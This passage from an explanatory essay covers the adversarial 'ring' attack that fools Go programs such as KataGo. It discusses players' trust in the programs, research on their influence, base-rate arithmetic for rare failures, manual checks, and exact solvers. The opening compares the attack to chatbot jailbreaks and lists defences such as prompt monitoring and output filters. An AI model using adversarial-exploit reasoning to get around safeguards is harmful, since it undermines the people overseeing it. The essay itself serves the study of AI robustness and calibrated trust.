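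The defenders also have different options. A company can watch for suspicious prompts, block users who send them, and add a separate filter to check a chatbot's answers. KataGo has to keep playing, and an attacker can practise on a downloaded copy without anyone noticing. But a KataGo user who runs into a ring loses only a game, while a single successful jailbreak could do real harm.

Gleave's argument from Go to chatbots is therefore an analogy. It best supports the narrow claim that we can't assume an AI system is safe just because it is very capable. KataGo is far better than people at Go and still fails badly in cases that a novice could handle. Go provides much weaker evidence about how hard it will be to fix a particular chatbot. A language model can read a written warning about a trick, though it may not apply it reliably, whereas KataGo can only learn about rings by playing games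 that contain them.

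## How players adjusted their trust in the programs

Since late 2022, anyone who studies with Go programs such as KataGo could have learned that they can misjudge large rings of stones in danger of capture. There is hardly any evidence that players began to rely on the programs less. They had little reason to in ordinary study, because such rings are rare. When one does come up, a person can often tell that the program is wrong, and there are several ways to check.

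### What players use the programs for

After a game, a player can load the record into a program and step through it. For each position, KataGo gives a win estimate, a score estimate and the moves it rates highest. In *Go Lives* (2026), Lantz interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse, who thinks the score estimate made KataGo far more useful for study than earlier programs. People judge a game by counting points, and the older programs showed only who was likely to win.

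Morse uses KataGo to test ideas. He might guess that a different move would have gained half a point, try it, find that the estimate falls by three points, and work out why. Before the programs, he would have had to rely on stronger players' judgment, and probably travel to Asia to find enough of them. He thinks weaker players often misuse the programs by treating Go as if it had an "answer sheet". In his view, they look up the move before they have a question, and are far too sure a move is right because KataGo rates it highly.

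Players also study openings with the programs and practise against them. Morse plays KataGo with 35 points of komi in his favour. Professionals can play FineArt, Tencent's program, on the Fox server with a two-stone handicap. Morse estimates that FineArt wins about 90% of those games.

Some broadcasts show a bar with KataGo's win rate and score, so viewers don't have to count. People can misread the bar, as happened in the final of a Chinese tournament on July 30, 2026. Ke Jie was losing to Dang Yifei, whose win rate reached 98.8%, according to 羊城晚报. A self-published account on a Chinese news portal, 中华网's *柯洁王中王冠军* (2026), reports that a commentator thought Ke had gained something with move 183. Many viewers doubted this because the bar still showed Dang above 90%. Dang then misjudged whether some stones were alive, and after move 184 the bar showed Ke at 96%.

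The program may have been right before that move. Dang had a winning position, but he still had to find the right moves. The viewers treated the program's judgment of the position as a forecast of how two tired people would play.

### How closely professionals follow them

羊城晚报 reported in July 2026 that professionals spend hours a day with the programs and that Shin Jin-seo spends more than ten. It also reported that 37.5% of his moves match the program's suggestions, compared with an average of 28.5%. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2026) traces these figures to a 2022 study of South Korea's professional league, so they can't show how players reacted to the ring attack. According to the same article, players try to copy the programs as closely as they can, even when they don't understand the moves, and competing professionally without AI is essentially impossible.

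Professionals can play the same move as a program without having copied it. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) compared more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo's choices. (The lead author is Minkyu Shin, not the player with the same surname.) About 40% matched, and the data include decades when nobody had a strong program to copy. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, where good players often agree.

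The researchers scored each move by how much it lowered KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the best move would have given a 52% chance of winning and the player's move gave 49%, the score was 100 − 3 = 97. The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Moves that took a game outside the recorded sequences improved by about 1.1 points on average, and other moves by about 0.6.

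How much players rely on the programs depends partly on whether they have learned to judge positions better or only memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues argue that memorisation can't explain all of the improvement, because scores also rose for moves that differed from KataGo's first choice, and for moves 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

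In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (2025), the competitive player tuesdaybornwhale replied that Go players memorise patterns for a single corner, not the whole board. In one of the player's practice games, the full position was new by move 7, but both sides played only memorised corner moves through move 36. Early in the game, several moves are also often about equally good, and players know many of them, so differing from KataGo's first choice is weak evidence of independent thought.

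This is a good objection to the tests. The player also points out that an earlier study by a related group found no improvement after move 60, although games last around 240 moves. The player concludes that professionals have mostly learned the programs' openings. That conclusion may go too far, because late in a game one side is often so far ahead that even a clear mistake barely changes the win estimate, which would make an improvement hard to see.

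A newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), does find a change beyond the opening, though in style rather than quality. It used KataGo's predictions of who would own each point to measure how strongly different fights on the board affect each other, then added up this measure over the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. The total began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then stayed high, which means modern professionals leave more of the board unsettled at once, as the programs do.

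The rise began eight years before AlphaGo's match, so today's programs can't be the whole cause. There is no sign that professionals returned to an older style after the ring attack, but the study groups about 150 games from 2020 to 2023 together. It also doesn't measure how much players trust a particular evaluation. Cerioli and colleagues warn that learners may passively copy a program's answers instead of reasoning for themselves.

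Both studies use KataGo to judge play. If players copied one of its mistakes, the 2023 study would count the mistake as good play. This probably has little effect on the averages, but it means neither study could reveal a blind spot that players had picked up from KataGo.

### What players said about the weakness

The players who first discussed the ring attack online had learned that KataGo fails on rings, but they still relied on it for the rest of the board and even used it to study its own failures. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, the player who got KataGo to abandon a large group used its analysis to confirm how bad that decision was. Another player used a newer KataGo network to analyze one of the adversary's wins and found the decisive mistake at move 223.

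Morse told Lantz that the ring attack no longer works because the developers trained KataGo on those positions. His claim is too confident, because new ring attacks beat the repaired networks and nobody seems to have tested the newest networks. Morse expects KataGo to have many other weaknesses, most harder for people to understand than rings. He finds hunting for them boring and "kind of rude", since developers can train KataGo on whatever people find.

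He also recalled that Shin Jin-seo, in commentaries on his own championship games, sometimes called KataGo's recommended move an error and gave the move he thought correct. This is the clearest example of a leading professional overruling the program, though the account is secondhand and doesn't involve rings.

Morse thinks Shin Jin-seo was at least as good as KataGo at working out sequences during their 2026 match, and that KataGo's real advantage was in judging which of several promising positions was best. If he is right, players should rely on the programs most for judging the whole board, and check more for themselves when the result depends on whether one group lives. This is one teacher's opinion, but it is consistent with the programs' failures on ring-shaped groups.

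Lee Sedol said that Go is no longer art "if you copy your moves from an answer key", according to *Article*, a forum post by towforce (2026). The post also quotes another top professional, who said the program seems to think "in a higher dimension". In March 2026, Kim reported in *Can't stop AI in Go* that Lee had lost to a program even with two handicap stones, and had barely won when he had unlimited time and the program had 20 seconds.

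Lee seems to think that players who train with the programs have become much stronger. 파이낸셜뉴스's *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (2026), a report on a September panel, says he compared the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the gap between heaven and earth. He does not mention rings in any of these remarks.

The evidence about how the discovery changed players' trust is anecdotal. Professionals still used the programs every day in 2026, but no one appears to have published a survey, taken before and after the discovery, of how often they question an evaluation or check a group's liberties themselves. The University of Oxford describes research into how Go programs affect professionals, teachers and learners, which may eventually provide better evidence.

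### Ke Jie's livestream

Ke Jie, who had lost to AlphaGo in 2017, said during a livestream that people could now beat the strongest programs by playing like a fool, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an August 20 post on a Chinese self-publishing platform.

Ke explained that researchers had used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and that people then found they could do it too. The player makes messy moves, the program follows along, and the player slowly wears it down. Ke said this works even after giving the program nine stones, and that it exploits a bug and doesn't take real strength.

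This is almost certainly the ring attack, because the weak program, the people who copied it and the nine-stone games all match. But messy moves alone don't beat KataGo, and the post doesn't describe any game in which Ke used the attack himself.

Ke Jie said he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo if he had known about the bug at the time. Nobody can test this, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. AlphaGo may well have had the bug, since other programs trained by similar methods misjudge rings of stones. But knowing about it might not have been enough for Ke to win. Kellin Pelrine learned the attack by studying many games and could practise against public programs, while Ke couldn't download AlphaGo and played it only a few times.

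The discovery shook Ke Jie, because a program that had beaten him so easily could lose to such silly play. He had once called AlphaGo perfect and said he would have little confidence against it even with a three-stone handicap. Now he asked whether AI was really all-powerful, and whether it was God.

Ke doesn't seem to have stopped using the programs. Three weeks earlier, 羊城晚报 had reported, citing unnamed insiders, that he had got over his resistance to AI and was training with several programs. If both reports are accurate, he was relying on the programs more while openly saying that people could fool them. These positions are consistent because his opponents are people, who don't normally lose large rings of stones.

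### Why ordinary use doesn't reveal the problem

In a Life in 19x19 forum thread about the 2022 attack, lightvector estimated that a faulty way of counting liberties works on more than 99.9% of the data from natural games. If so, a user would rarely notice the fault.

Suppose one game in 1,000 has a large ring whose safety is in doubt, and the program misjudges half of those games and one in 1,000 of the others. In a million games, it would misjudge 500 of the 1,000 with such a ring and 999 of the other 999,000. That is 1,499 errors, or about 0.15% of games.

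An opponent who can force a ring in every game faces a program that errs half the time. Suppose developers then reduce the error rate on rings from 50% to 5%:

| How often a ring appears | Error rate before the repair | Error rate after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 1,000 | 0.15% | 0.10% |
| 1 game in 10 | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Every game | 50% | 5% |

The repair makes almost no difference to an ordinary user, though it makes a tenfold difference to the attacker. Someone who reviews one game a day would see a ring in danger about once every three years, and a misjudged one about once every five and a half. So even after years of good experience with the program, that person would know almost nothing about how well it judges rings.

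A real attacker may also do better than the 50% in this example by learning which rings the program misjudges. The original adversary won nearly all its games against the 2022 network.

Calibrated trust means relying on a program as much as its reliability in the case at hand justifies. In this example, a reviewer can reasonably accept the program's judgment in an ordinary game, but once a large ring of stones is in danger of capture, that judgment is no better than a coin toss, even if nobody set the ring up on purpose.

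### Checking a ring

A reviewer should first look for large groups that form a closed loop, or would with one more stone. A ring with two solid eyes is alive, but without them its safety may depend on a capturing race. The reviewer should also check rings that the program considers dead, because a program that hasn't learned a concept will usually make errors in both directions, as a contributor to *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* pointed out.

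The next step is to count liberties by hand, marking each empty point to avoid counting it twice. Suppose a black ring has seven liberties and no eyes. The white group inside it has nine, and the weakest white group outside has six. No two groups share liberties, White can't add any, and capturing either white group would save the ring.

Black needs nine moves to capture the inner group, but White needs only seven to capture Black's ring, so Black can't win that race. But Black can capture the outer group in six moves, so the ring survives even if White moves first. If the outer group had eight liberties instead, White would capture the ring even if Black moved first. A 98% win estimate for Black might be right in the first case and badly wrong in the second, although the boards look almost the same.

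Shared liberties, kos or ways to gain liberties often complicate real positions. The reviewer can then play out the capture, filling the ring's liberties one by one and choosing the best defence each time. If the program's estimate stays high and then collapses just before the capture, the reviewer should go back and try other defences. If none works, the ring was already lost and the earlier estimate was wrong. If one works, the estimate may have been right, but only if the player would have found that defence.

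A reviewer can also change a stone or two so that the ring no longer closes, then compare the program's estimates for the two positions. The edit should keep the score and every group's liberties as close to the original as possible. A large swing, like those David Wu found, is a warning sign, but the reviewer has to check that the edit didn't save or kill a group. Breaking the ring with a crosscut is a better test than leaving a gap, because KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing.

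Finally, the reviewer can add visits, though the total on the screen may be misleading because KataGo's analysis mode, by default, spreads its search over many possible next moves to show people more evaluations. One player in the same forum thread found that after 5,000 visits, the top move had received only 2.7% of them, or about 135. Turning this setting off helps. Playing the move on the board first also helps, because the setting affects only the first move of the search.

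If the estimate changes sharply with more visits, the first figure was unreliable, but a stable estimate is only modestly reassuring because KataGo has chosen losing moves in some ring positions even after a billion visits. Counting by hand is faster and often more informative.

### Why confidence and a second program don't settle it

These checks are still useful when the program estimates a 99% chance of winning. The estimate comes from the same network that misjudged the ring, so a high figure doesn't show that the network counted correctly.

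A win estimate can be accurate on average and still fail in a rare kind of position. Suppose KataGo gives one side a 99% chance of winning in each of 100,000 positions, and that side loses 1,000 of them, as predicted. If 100 of the positions contain a ring in danger, the favoured side could lose half of those and 950 of the rest, and the estimate would still be accurate overall.

A win rate also doesn't measure how many points a mistake loses. On tuesdaybornwhale's home computer, White's chance of winning on an empty board was 60% with 7.5 points of komi and 44% with 6.5. A single point can change the estimate by 16 percentage points early on, while a much larger mistake may barely move it once one side is far ahead. The score estimate helps, but it is also less reliable when the lead is extreme, according to a contributor to the forum thread.

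A second program would be a better check if its mistakes were independent of the first program's. Two programs that each misjudge half of all rings would both be wrong about only a quarter of them if their mistakes were independent, but about half if they misjudged the same rings. In the second case, their agreement would add no information. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo learned in much the same way as KataGo, and Wang and colleagues found that the same adversary could sometimes beat them too.

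Comparing programs is still useful for ordinary positions. Cerioli and colleagues checked KataGo's ownership predictions against Leela Zero's, which was reasonable for a study of professional games. Disagreement between programs about a ring is a good reason to look more closely, but the ring is still worth checking if they agree.

### What an exact solver can prove

A life-and-death solver tries to prove whether a particular group can live, whereas KataGo estimates who is likely to win. To prove that Black can live, the solver has to find a black move, then an answer to every possible white reply, and so on, until some of the black stones are pass-alive, meaning they would be safe even if White could make unlimited moves in a row.

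If the solver had to consider the whole board, it would usually have far too many possible replies to check. Shih and colleagues use a method that finds the points that matter, which are called the relevance zone. A white move outside the zone can't affect the proof, so the solver can treat it as a pass. The proof then holds for any other board with the same stones inside the zone.

The better of the two versions tested solved 83 of 106 problems from a well-known book by the professional Cho Chikun, each within five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. It typically examined about 200,000 positions before solving a problem. An older method had solved 11.

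The solver also uses a neural network, which suggests moves to try first. That network can be wrong too, especially about rare patterns, but its mistakes only slow the solver down and don't make a finished proof false. In one problem, the network misjudged the first two moves of the solution, but the solver still proved that White could live. The solver also found a second correct first move that the book doesn't list.

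Proving that a move lets a group live doesn't mean it's the best move in a game. In another problem, the faster version proved that Black could live by sacrificing two stones, which the book counts as a failure because it leaves Black with less territory. A proof also has to end with pass-alive stones, so a group that survives only in a seki wouldn't count. If the solver runs out of time, it hasn't proved whether the group lives or dies.

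The test for pass-alive groups handles rings correctly, including the two-headed dragon. It is harder to prove what will happen before a ring reaches such a position, because a large ring can have liberties all over the board and the relevance zone might have to cover most of it. Solvers are therefore most likely to help near the end of a capturing race, when few liberties remain. Nobody appears to have published a test of a solver on the rings that beat KataGo.
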